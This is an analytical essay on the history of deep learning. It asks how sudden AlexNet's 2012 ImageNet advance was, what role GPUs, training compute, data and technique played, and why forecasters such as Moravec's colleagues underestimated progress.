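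The lowest error rate on ImageNet fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points, to 16.4 percent, between 2011 and 2012. The second drop was 3.9 times as large as the first, equal to about four years of progress at the earlier rate, so the 2012 result was about three years ahead of the trend.

Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring this advance, because cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. A logarithmic scale instead treats equal proportional falls in the error rate as equal progress. Dividing 1 by the error rate gives the average number of pictures per mistake, which rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1.

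| Measure | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Ratio | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

The last column matches the results in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, published in 2020. None of the three jumps reaches ten years, the group's minimum for a "substantial" discontinuity.

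This is modest by historical standards. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports on 37 technological trends and ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts looked for trends that people thought had jumped, so large jumps are more common in its collection than in technology generally. Computer chess is a closer comparison. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that chess programs made a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007. The blogger srconstantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) dates a jump in chess ratings to 2008 and links it to better hardware. The program involved did not use deep learning.

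### A trend made of two numbers

The main weakness of the AlexNet result is that the contest was only two years old. AI Impacts admits that the shape of the earlier trend is "entirely ambiguous". The whole trend is the difference between two winning scores. The jump in the raw error rate is three years, but it would be almost six if the 2010 winner had done one point better, and less than two if it had done one point worse.

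An error of that size is quite possible, because the categories changed between the first two contests. The organisers dropped some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could sensibly draw a box around them. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, since the numbers of categories and training pictures stayed about the same. Comparing the years is reasonable for the fall from 28.2 to 6.7 percent over four years, but less so for a difference of 2.4 points.

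The answer also depends on which results count as the old trend. The older methods improved by only about one point a year between 2010 and 2012. At that rate they would have needed almost ten more years to reach AlexNet's score, or almost 13 years on the logarithmic scale. AI Impacts asked a slightly different question, but this one is arguably closer to what people mean when they call AlexNet a breakthrough.

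The ten-year threshold is also flawed, because even a perfect program could not have met it on the raw error rate in 2012. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a fall of 11 × 2.4 = 26.4 points, and the best previous error was only 25.8 percent. The other two measures are fairer tests, since an error of about 10 percent on the logarithmic scale, or 13 percent on the reciprocal one, would have been enough.

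A measure of single jumps also leaves out the progress that followed. The winning entry made 9 percent fewer errors than the previous year's winner in 2011, 36 percent fewer in 2012, 29 percent fewer in 2013, 43 percent fewer in 2014 and 47 percent fewer in 2015. The improvements in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's in 2012. From 2011 to 2015, the logarithm of the error fell more than five times as fast as it had from 2010 to 2011, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a much faster trend than a single leap.

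There are only about seven results, so they can be read in different ways. In a note added to the January 2017 post, srconstantin describes ImageNet progress on a logarithmic scale as roughly linear with a discontinuity in 2012. In *more on progress in image recognition*, srconstantin (2017) says only that the same data looks linear.

Researchers now look for changes of pace by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and finds that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But on simulated data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Progress on ImageNet sped up by much more than a factor of two, but there is far less data from before the change.

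### The case that it was sudden

The losing teams' scores are good evidence that the older methods were close to a limit. In 2012 their four best error rates were 26.2, 27.0, 27.1 and 29.6 percent. The University of Tokyo's team had improved from 44.6 percent in 2010 to 36.0 in 2011 and 26.2 in 2012, while Xerox, the 2011 winner, went from 25.8 to 27.1 percent. Weaker teams were catching up with the leaders, but none of the losing teams beat Xerox's 2011 score. AlexNet's error rate was about ten percentage points below this limit.

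Only one of the six teams listed for 2012 used a deep convolutional network, but the vast majority of teams did in 2013. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the individual entries and comments, "Rarely do new techniques conquer so quickly".

Switching to convolutional networks didn't guarantee a better score, though. Girshick and colleagues note that most entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest used them, with very uneven results. A team from the University of Toronto, where AlexNet was developed, scored 11.5 percent, barely ahead of the 10.5 percent scored by a team using an older method. Another team with a convolutional network scored 1.0 percent. The large gain came a year later, when the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 percent. More training data accounts for some of that rise, but the 2013 winner's system gained only 3.7 points when its developers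 retrained it on the larger 2014 collection.

### The case that it was gradual

Adam Coates, who then directed Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, gives a different account in McKinsey's *Ask the AI experts*. He says AI seemed to outsiders to make little progress for a long time and then advance suddenly, while researchers saw "a very slow ramp-up". By his account, deep learning systems improved for years before they overtook the hand-engineered systems that companies used, at a "crossover point" around 2012.

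Two made-up curves show how this works. Suppose an older method improves by one point a year, while neural networks start far behind but make a quarter fewer errors each year:

| Year | Older method | Neural networks | Best error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 68% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 29% |
| 3 | 28% | 38% | 28% |
| 4 | 27% | 29% | 27% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| 7 | 24% | 12% | 12% |

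Both methods improve smoothly, and the neural networks make their largest gains in the first few years, while their error is still higher than the other method's. But someone who follows only the lowest error sees it fall by one point a year and then by five points in one year. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a discontinuity of four years. A jump about the size of AlexNet's can therefore appear in the lowest error even if neither method improved suddenly.

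*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes a more general form of this effect. Suppose a model's underlying score is z = a log s + b, where s is its size, and a test gives 1 if z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. As the model grows, its score rises smoothly, but the test result jumps from 0 to 1. Winning a contest is also an all-or-nothing test, with the best rival's score as the threshold.

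Some evidence supports the slow improvement that Coates describes. Girshick and colleagues point out that researchers had used convolutional networks to find objects for at least two decades, though mostly for narrow categories such as faces and pedestrians. In speech recognition, neural networks gave small gains in the early 1990s and roughly matched the best systems in 2009, so their progress was visible before they overtook other methods. srconstantin reports that the best error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits fell from 0.7–0.8 percent in 1998 to 0.4 percent within five years and 0.23 percent within 15. Progress was uneven even there, with little change between the fifth year and the tenth.

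For ordinary photographs, how well large convolutional networks would have done before 2012 is mostly a guess, because neither Hinton's group nor LeCun's entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011. If either group had entered such a network in 2011 and nearly won, the 2012 result would have surprised fewer people. AlexNet's ten-point lead may be partly due to how long such networks had been absent from the contest.

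The gradual account also doesn't make the change less real for the people who used these systems. A company had no reason to switch to a new method, however quickly it was improving, until it made fewer mistakes than the company's existing one.

### Images, speech and language compared

The jump may have been larger in object detection than in naming objects. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Object Detection in 20 Years*, report that R-CNN raised the score on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC from 33.7 to 58.5 percent. By 2015 another network had reached 76.8 percent. The comparison with 33.7 percent overstates R-CNN's gain, because the older system was no longer the best available. On the 2010 version, R-CNN beat the previous record by 13.3 points. That would be 13 years of progress if the older methods had been gaining one point a year, or 27 years if they had been gaining half a point.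 Progress before R-CNN was so slow that the exact number of years means little.

In speech recognition, the size of the advance depends on which older system is used for comparison. Microsoft's 2011 network made about a third fewer errors on Switchboard than a fairly plain older system, a gain equal to six to seven years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. This comparison better shows what the new method added. The better guide to how far the record moved is the network's lead over the strongest older system, which was worth about one year of progress on one test and almost nothing on the other.

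As of January 2017, srconstantin found no clear sign that deep learning had beaten existing trends in language tasks. Programs had become steadily better at choosing sentences that answer a question, and the neural networks used from 2014 on were not a sharp improvement on the best systems of 2013. The best program for recognising paraphrases did not use deep learning. Translation scores were too inconsistent to show a trend. On BLEU's scale from 0 to 1, the top score for Arabic to English was 0.48 in 2008 and about 0.4 in 2012, but the drop probably reflects different tests more than worse translations. srconstantin considered only a few tasks and was writing before transformers changed the field.

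### Scores, methods and beliefs

How sudden the advance was depends on what is measured. The best score in image recognition jumped, but only by a few years' worth of progress, and the faster improvement that followed mattered more. The best results in speech recognition improved less abruptly, and there was no clear jump in language in these years.

The strongest evidence that the advance was sudden is the change of method in image recognition. This evidence doesn't depend on the choice of scale or on a two-year trend. Methods changed more slowly in language, robotics and medicine.

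People's beliefs also changed quickly, but somewhat later than the scores. At the 2012 workshop, vision researchers were still arguing about what AlexNet's win meant. People who studied progress from outside had even more trouble seeing the change. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. AI Impacts summarises that report as finding steeply diminishing gains in accuracy for machine learning, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Part of the slowdown may have come from measuring progress by accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 percent. For the same reason, srconstantin wrote in 2017 that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then withdrew the claim after looking at the logarithm of the error.

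## Why did methods from the 1980s start to work only around 2012?

The main parts of AlexNet were more than 20 years old. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and LeCun's convolutional networks were reading digits by 1989. By 2012 researchers had far more computing power, far more labelled pictures and somewhat better training methods. Computing power probably mattered most. Data mattered a great deal for photographs but much less for speech, and training methods mattered less at first than many researchers believed.

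### A thousand times more weights

LeCun's 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, and Understanding AI notes few other differences in their design. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training pictures. AlexNet had 1,000 times as many weights and 20 times as many pictures (1.2 million photographs against 60,000 digits), so training it took roughly 20,000 times as much computation.

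Even enthusiasts badly underestimated how much computing power neural networks needed. In 1990 Jeff Dean, who later led AI research at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis on training a neural network with 64 processors instead of one, convinced that this would let it solve more interesting problems. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean says the networks actually needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer, and he credits Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, with supplying it from about 2008. But doubling every 18 months from 1990 to 2008 increases power only by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,000, so much of the rest had to come from a different kind of chip.

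### Graphics chips

An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, very quickly. A GPU has hundreds of simpler cores that work at once, because a video game needs similar calculations for every part of the screen. Backpropagation also needs many similar calculations that can be done at once. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, each unit adds up 1,000 products, and no unit depends on another's result. The error signal going back through the layer is calculated with similar sums.

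Until 2007, researchers who wanted to use a GPU this way had to write their calculations as drawing operations. A few managed it, including Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung, who made a neural network run almost 20 times faster in 2004. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in something close to an ordinary programming language. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 percent, although the financial crisis must explain part of that.

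Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, showed how to train deep networks on GPUs using CUDA. The main difficulty was moving data. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the job took about 20 milliseconds, of which the GPU spent only 0.5 percent calculating and the rest copying numbers to and from the card. To reduce this copying, they kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the training examples over in large blocks.

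"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) reported training networks 12 to 72 times faster on a GPU than on ordinary processors, with the biggest gains for the biggest networks. A network with 45 million weights processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day. Another, with about 100 million weights, trained in around a day instead of several weeks. By comparison, a well-known deep network from 2006 for recognizing handwritten digits had 1.6 million weights.

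### Plain backpropagation on a GPU

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested more directly whether the old method had simply lacked computing power. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they asked whether deep networks really failed with ordinary backpropagation or "just need more training time". They trained non-convolutional networks with two to nine hidden layers on the standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Their programs slightly rotated, stretched and distorted the digits before every pass, so the networks rarely trained on the same picture twice.

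The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It got 0.35 percent of the test digits wrong, and the previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39 percent. That is a difference of four digits in 10,000, so the record means little. The important result is that plain backpropagation worked at all in a network this deep. Training took 114 hours on a GPU that ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the GPU, the same experiment would have taken about half a year, and few researchers would wait that long to test an unfashionable idea.

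Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. By 2014 most contest-winning networks without feedback connections were convolutional networks trained on GPUs, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

### How training compute grew

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for 123 important systems going back to 1952. The research group Epoch AI has published figures for the years since 2010, and its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, covers the largest recent language models.

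| Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022, without the very largest | 6 months | 4.3 times | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Since 2010 | 6 months | 4.4 times | Epoch AI |
| Largest language models since 2020 | 5 months | 5 times | Epoch AI |

The first row is based on only 19 systems, but the change of pace is large and happened at about the right time to help explain the breakthrough. However, Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump, and their results barely change if the new era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost 500 times as many as the network that won the traffic-sign contest in 2011, but slightly fewer than a Google network published two months before AlexNet.

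The faster growth is partly a result of the breakthrough, because people paid for larger networks once large ones worked. Since 2023, the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold each year, and most of the difference between that and fivefold growth comes from extra spending. For the years before 2012, the slower trend in the first row is the better guide to the computing power researchers had.

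### Fifteen million photographs

When Fei-Fei Li began planning ImageNet, the most popular image dataset for object recognition had 20 categories. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) recall that most people in the field were working on better algorithms and that concentrating on data was "fairly contrarian". In 2007, a few months into the project, a mentor told Li, "I think you've taken this idea way too far."

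Li's group took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and looked for pictures with internet search engines. A search for "poodle" mostly returned portraits with the dog in the middle, so the group also searched for phrases like "German shepherd in the kitchen" and translated the names into other languages. People then had to check every picture, which Li and her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years.

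Amazon had recently launched Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2009 about 50,000 people in 167 countries checked the pictures, with three people looking at each one. The finished collection had 14 or 15 million pictures, depending on the source, in almost 22,000 categories. Li's group presented it in the poster session of a 2009 conference, where it got little attention.

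The mentor's doubts were reasonable. A huge collection of pictures was of limited use with the methods of 2007, because researchers could not design a template by hand that took account of millions of them. The support vector machines that won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, were trained on over a million labelled pictures and still misclassified more than a quarter of the test pictures, so data alone was clearly not enough.

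Speech recognition had its data much earlier, so something else had held it back. Researchers recorded the Switchboard telephone calls in the early 1990s, well over a decade before Microsoft trained a deep network on them.

### Starting weights and pretraining

One technical problem was how to choose the random weights at the start of training. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the total is typically √1,000, or about 32, times as large as a single term. If the weights are around 0.01, the signal shrinks to 0.32 of its size in each layer, and to about 0.0001 of its original size after eight layers. With weights of around 1/√1,000, or 0.032, it stays about the same size.

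Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule for setting the size of a network's starting weights in 2010, and LeCun seems to have used a similar one in 1989. The starting weights of Cireşan and colleagues had a typical size of 0.029, which is close to ideal for layers of about 1,000 units. Their "plain" backpropagation therefore avoided the badly sized starting weights that had ruined many earlier attempts.

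The technique that got the most attention was pretraining, which Hinton and colleagues introduced for deep networks in 2006. It trains one layer at a time, without labels. A layer looks at a real picture and its units switch on or off. The program then works backwards from those units to make up a picture of its own, and shows that to the layer. Each weight between a pixel and a unit changes by

step size × (how often both are on with real pictures − how often both are on with made-up pictures)

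If a pixel and a unit are on together 60 percent of the time with real pictures and 40 percent with made-up ones, a step size of 0.01 raises the weight between them by 0.002. The made-up pictures gradually become more like the real ones, which means the layer has learned patterns in the data. The next layer is then trained on this layer's outputs. Once all the layers have been trained, ordinary backpropagation with labels adjusts the whole network, starting from weights that are already useful.

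In *Deep Learning* (2020), Schmidhuber dates the first very deep network with this kind of pretraining to 1991, though he has his own claim to priority to defend. Pretraining turned out not to be essential. It had helped Microsoft's speech recogniser only slightly, and neither the 2010 digit network nor AlexNet used it.

Rectified units, which pass the training signal back without shrinking it, made a clearer difference. In the AlexNet group's test, they sped up training about six times. This helped, but hardware improved far more. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that the computing power a euro could buy grew 100 to 1,000 times each decade, or about 600 to 16,000 times over the 14 years from 1998 to 2012.

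### Taking modern technique back to 1989

Andrej Karpathy tested technique on its own in 2022. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small pictures. Training had taken three days on a 1989 workstation and took 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original data had disappeared, so he made a substitute from a later collection. LeCun's network had got 5.0 percent of its test digits wrong, and the copy got 4.09 percent wrong. Karpathy then added later techniques one at a time:

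| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 network, rebuilt | 4.09% |
| With a newer formula for the training error | 4.38% |
| And a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| And slightly shifted copies of the pictures, with more passes | 2.19% |
| And dropout and rectified units, with still more passes | 1.59% |
| 1989 network with seven times as much data | 2.74% |
| All the new techniques and seven times as much data | 1.25% |

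Technique alone removed about 60 percent of the errors, and extra data alone removed about a third. Rectified units by themselves hardly helped, probably because a shrinking signal isn't much of a problem in a network with four layers. The test set had only 2,007 digits, so the difference between 1.59 and 1.25 percent could easily be due to chance.

For small networks, this is good evidence that technique mattered. In principle, someone in 1989 could have had most of these gains by training for 12 days instead of three. But Karpathy knew which techniques to try, and each attempt took him minutes. A researcher in 1989 would have waited days to test each idea, including the ones that failed, so slow computers also delayed the discovery of better techniques. After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought that going much further would take a larger network, and therefore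 a faster computer.

### Measuring the shares

Each cause's contribution to an improvement is hard to measure because it depends on which change comes first. In Karpathy's experiment, new technique cuts the error rate by 2.50 points, from 4.09 to 1.59 percent, if it comes before the extra data, but by only 1.49 points, from 2.74 to 1.25 percent, if it comes after. A standard solution, called the Shapley value, is to average over all possible orders. This gives technique about 2.0 points and data about 0.8, or roughly 70 and 30 percent of the improvement. The shares leave out computing power almost entirely, because the small network limits what more computing power could add.

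Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the same method on 124 networks tested on ImageNet, but also included compute. They attribute 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, the 2015 winner, to better algorithms and 35 percent to more compute. For the improvement from AlexNet to a much larger 2022 network, the shares are 42 percent for algorithms, 44 percent for compute and 15 percent for data. They estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of four to 25 months.

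So technique mattered a lot after 2012, but it may have mattered less before then. The measurements start with AlexNet, and only a handful of people were improving deep networks in 2005, compared with thousands by 2015.

Some improvements also help more in larger networks. An earlier estimate held that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements on small networks, added published estimates for others, and could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large networks. Transformers needed 8 times less compute than recurrent networks to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the amount of compute used in 2023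 gives a factor of about 350.

A made-up case shows how this happens. Suppose an old method halves its errors with every 100-fold increase in compute, a new method does so with every tenfold increase, and both make equally many errors on a small computer. With 100 times the original compute, the new method makes a quarter of its original errors. The old method needs 10,000 times the original compute to match that, so the new one is now 100 times as efficient, although a comparison on the small computer would have shown no difference.

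The figure of 350 is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. But Gundlach and colleagues conclude that people may overlook an important method because it looks modest at small scale, and this fits the 1990s well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason for their result. Researchers may have found algorithms that work better on large computers because their own computers were getting larger. If so, researchers with small computers and little data would have found methods suited to those conditions, and support vector machines are a fair example.

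### Could it have happened in 2000 or 2005?

*Understanding AI* argues that LeCun could not have trained a network like AlexNet in the early 1990s, because the necessary chips and images did not exist. That seems right, but it is harder to judge whether it would have been possible in 2000 or 2005.

An ordinary computer would have needed about 15 years to do AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2000, assuming a billion useful operations a second, and just under four years in 2005, assuming four billion. At $1,500 a machine, a group could have done this in about a month with 200 computers in 2000, for $300,000, or with 50 in 2005, for $75,000. A second estimate, which starts from the price of AlexNet's two graphics cards, about $1,000, gives similar results. If prices fell as fast as Cireşan and colleagues estimate, the same computing power would have cost $250,000 to $4 million in 2000 and $25,000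 to $130,000 in 2005.

The harder problem was connecting the machines. AlexNet's training adjusted the weights about 840,000 times. If the pictures were divided among several computers, they would have to exchange corrections for 60 million weights, about 240 megabytes, at each adjustment. Over a typical office network in 2000, at 100 megabits a second, these exchanges alone would have taken six months. Over a network ten times as fast, which was affordable by 2005, they would have taken 19 days. A supercomputer would have solved this problem in 2000, but at a much higher price. Better ways of dividing the work would also have helped, and Google used some of them in 2012 to train a network on 1,000 machines.

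Getting such a neural network right also takes many trial runs. In 2005 each run would have taken about a month and a half, including the exchanges. If the group needed 50 runs within a year, it would have had to buy about seven of these clusters, for roughly $500,000. In 2000, over the slower computer network, a run would have taken about seven months. Each cluster could have finished only one run in a year, so the group would have needed 50 clusters, at a cost of $15 million. Neither figure includes the researchers' pay.

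Labeling would have been less of an obstacle than one might think from the history of ImageNet. The ImageNet contest used roughly 1.3 million pictures, only about a tenth of the collection. If three people had each spent five seconds on every picture, the work would have taken about 5,400 hours and cost $54,000 at $10 an hour. Checking and rejecting unsuitable pictures might have multiplied the cost several times, but a well-funded group could still have paid it. Finding enough varied photographs would have been difficult in 2000, when digital cameras were new and image search barely existed, but it was much easier by 2005.

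For speech recognition, the recordings already existed. One pass through 309 hours of phone calls with Microsoft's 45-million-weight network takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would have kept a single computer in 2000 busy for almost a year. Training needs several passes, so the total number of operations is probably not far from AlexNet's.

A well-funded group could therefore probably have made the speech breakthrough by 2005, and quite possibly the image recognition breakthrough too. In 2000 it could just about have managed speech, but was unlikely to have managed photographs. The strongest argument against even the 2005 date is that the group would have needed to know what to build. Dropout didn't exist, few people knew how to choose starting weights, and convolutional networks had done badly on large pictures. The group would have had to spend half a million dollars or more on a method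 that most experts had abandoned, with no small experiment to show that it would work.

Such a backer would have been hard to find. In 2009, after Hinton's group got surprisingly good speech results with CUDA, he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. When he then asked Nvidia for a free one, the company refused.

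## Why were forecasters surprised, and did anyone see it coming?

Deep learning surprised most forecasters mainly because they based their forecasts on existing methods and couldn't work out what thousands of times more computing power and data would do. A few people expected much faster progress, and the roboticist Hans Moravec made the most careful case for it. He was right that computing power mattered a great deal, but his argument gave no reason to expect a jump around 2012.

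### Expecting the same methods to last

In the 1990s, forecasters mostly assumed that researchers would keep improving existing methods. Wilpon did not allow for any revolution in his predicted dates for speech recognition, and each row of Furui's table up to 2000 was a bigger version of the one before.

If the past trend had continued, machines would have recognised speech as well as people by about 2007. Most speech researchers gave much later dates, presumably because they expected the gains to shrink. They were right about the methods of the time, since errors fell much more slowly after 2000, but they wrongly expected those methods to last. In 2009 the median researcher expected most recognisers to use hidden Markov models until 2033.

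The history of their own field should have made forecasters less sure that progress would be gradual. The theory of hidden Markov models dates from the late 1960s, but only a handful of organisations used it for speech until the mid-1980s, according to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*. Then the models beat other approaches in ARPA's speech programme, and by 1993 they dominated the field in dozens of laboratories. Deep networks took over in much the same way about 25 years after hidden Markov models did.

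AI as a whole had also changed methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, says that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". By 1994, statistics was replacing hand-written rules in language research. These cases are too few to calculate a rate, but they made another change of method within 20 or 30 years fairly likely.

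### Experts on their own subfield

Hanson asked AI researchers about their own subfields, and Moore asked speech researchers about speech. But much of what transformed image recognition came from outside the field. The chips were developed for video games, the photographs came from the internet, and the people who checked them were hired through a website for small paid tasks. A vision researcher refining edge features in 2005 had little reason to follow these developments.

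This explanation works less well for speech. Researchers had been adding neural networks to their recognisers since the early 1990s, so they already had the technology that later replaced Gaussian mixtures. They had also tested networks of the size they could train at the time, and the gains were small.

People who worked on neural networks could misjudge them too. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that he and two colleagues came up with backpropagation in 1981, unaware of earlier work. It did badly on the first problem they tried, so they dropped it. In 1985 he went back to the same problem and found the method worked pretty well.

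### Leaving out computing power and data

Some researchers did not think faster computers were important. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that existing computers were already good enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought AI only needed some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Anyone who believed this had no reason to look at chip prices when forecasting AI.

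Speech researchers did treat computing power as important. Makhoul and Schwartz reported that workstations had become about 100 times faster in a decade, and said the field could use another hundredfold increase in speed and memory. They also thought limited computing power was one reason neural networks had brought only small improvements. They expected faster machines to produce "significant advances", but didn't say when or how large these would be.

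So the explanation is only partly right. Many people knew that computing power and data mattered, but hardly anyone had a way to predict what a thousandfold increase in either would do.

### The cost of a bold forecast

After two AI winters, researchers who promised a breakthrough risked looking foolish. If this risk strongly affected their forecasts, we would expect them to have been more hopeful in private than in public. The speech surveys suggest the opposite, since the results of Moore's 1997 survey were so negative that researchers at first kept them private.

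The fear of looking foolish probably harmed research more than it harmed forecasts. It helped keep students away from neural networks, so few people were producing evidence that might have changed forecasts.

### How much of the surprise is hindsight?

People can remember being surprised even if they never made a forecast. This matters most for computer vision, where there seem to be no dated forecasts from the early 1990s. Much of the evidence for surprise comes from later recollections, including those of the people who built AlexNet, but some is from 2012, such as Karpathy's October blog post and the argument at that year's contest workshop about what AlexNet's win meant.

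The 2009 survey gave 2035 as the date for human-level speech transcription. That was 14 to 19 years too late, judged by Microsoft's claim of human parity in 2016 or the benchmark results of 2021. Those tests were narrow and don't fully settle the question, but the error is too large to attribute to hindsight.

### Moravec's argument

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists know fairly well what it does, and robot vision programs do something similar. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

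1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec then estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match the brain. He checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought the world champion, Garry Kasparov, might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would sound about as plausible.

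Moravec argued that AI had achieved so little in 40 years because its programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Spending on machines had fallen as fast as the price of computing. In *Power and Presence* (1998), which summarizes a chapter of his book, he writes that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program rose, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. If he was right, the slow progress before 1990 was a poor guide to what would follow.

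Moravec's last step was to work out when the hardware would be affordable. A personal computer had just over 100 MIPS in 1997, so it needed to become about a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. If each doubling took a year, as he thought it did in the late 1990s, this would happen in 2017. At 18 months per doubling, the rate of the 1980s, it would happen in 2027, and at two years, in 2037. He expected suitable machines for about $1,000 in the 2020s, and thought human abilities would follow. He wrote that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at this and considered a few centuries more believable.

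Moravec's colleagues, who later thought him too optimistic, had once found him horribly pessimistic. In 1974 he estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations per second, a million times more than AI's computers could do. He raised the figure tenfold in the 1980s and tenfold again in the 1990s. The date he predicted for matching the brain hardly changed between the last two estimates, because computing was also getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

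### A rising flood

Moravec expected AI to improve steadily. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skills on the peaks. Computers were like water slowly flooding this landscape, and he estimated that at the 1998 rate they would cover the peaks within about 50 years. The only sudden change he described came in about 1990, when AI programs were no longer limited to computers running at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). His account gave no reason to expect image recognition to improve more in 2012 than in 2009.

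His estimates were still useful for judging when a task might become possible. He thought finding three-dimensional objects in clutter would take about 10,000 MIPS, which personal computers would have reached between 2004 and 2007 at the two faster rates. He also expected training to run on computers up to 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots. AlexNet's training ran at about a trillion operations per second, or roughly 1 million MIPS, which is about 100 times his 10,000 MIPS estimate and so within that range.

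The hardware arrived more or less on schedule. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money, that could do around 80 trillion calculations a second. That is close to Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, though the comparison is rough because a graphics card reaches this speed only on certain kinds of calculation. But by late 2026 AI could hold long conversations and prove new theorems, so his forecast looks far better than his colleagues' forecasts of centuries.

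His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In 1998 he expected robots to move and perceive about as well as lizards by 2010, but in 2015 some of the world's best rescue robots were falling over in front of doors. He also did not expect neural networks to be the answer. Other ways of organising control and learning, designed for particular situations, seemed to him "much superior" for robots.

### Objections to Moravec

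Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that Moravec's argument had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI. But he asked whose computers set the pace of progress. If the typical researcher's computer did, then firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up AI enormously. If the fastest computer that any AI researcher had did, then Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had used a fast computer before 1990.

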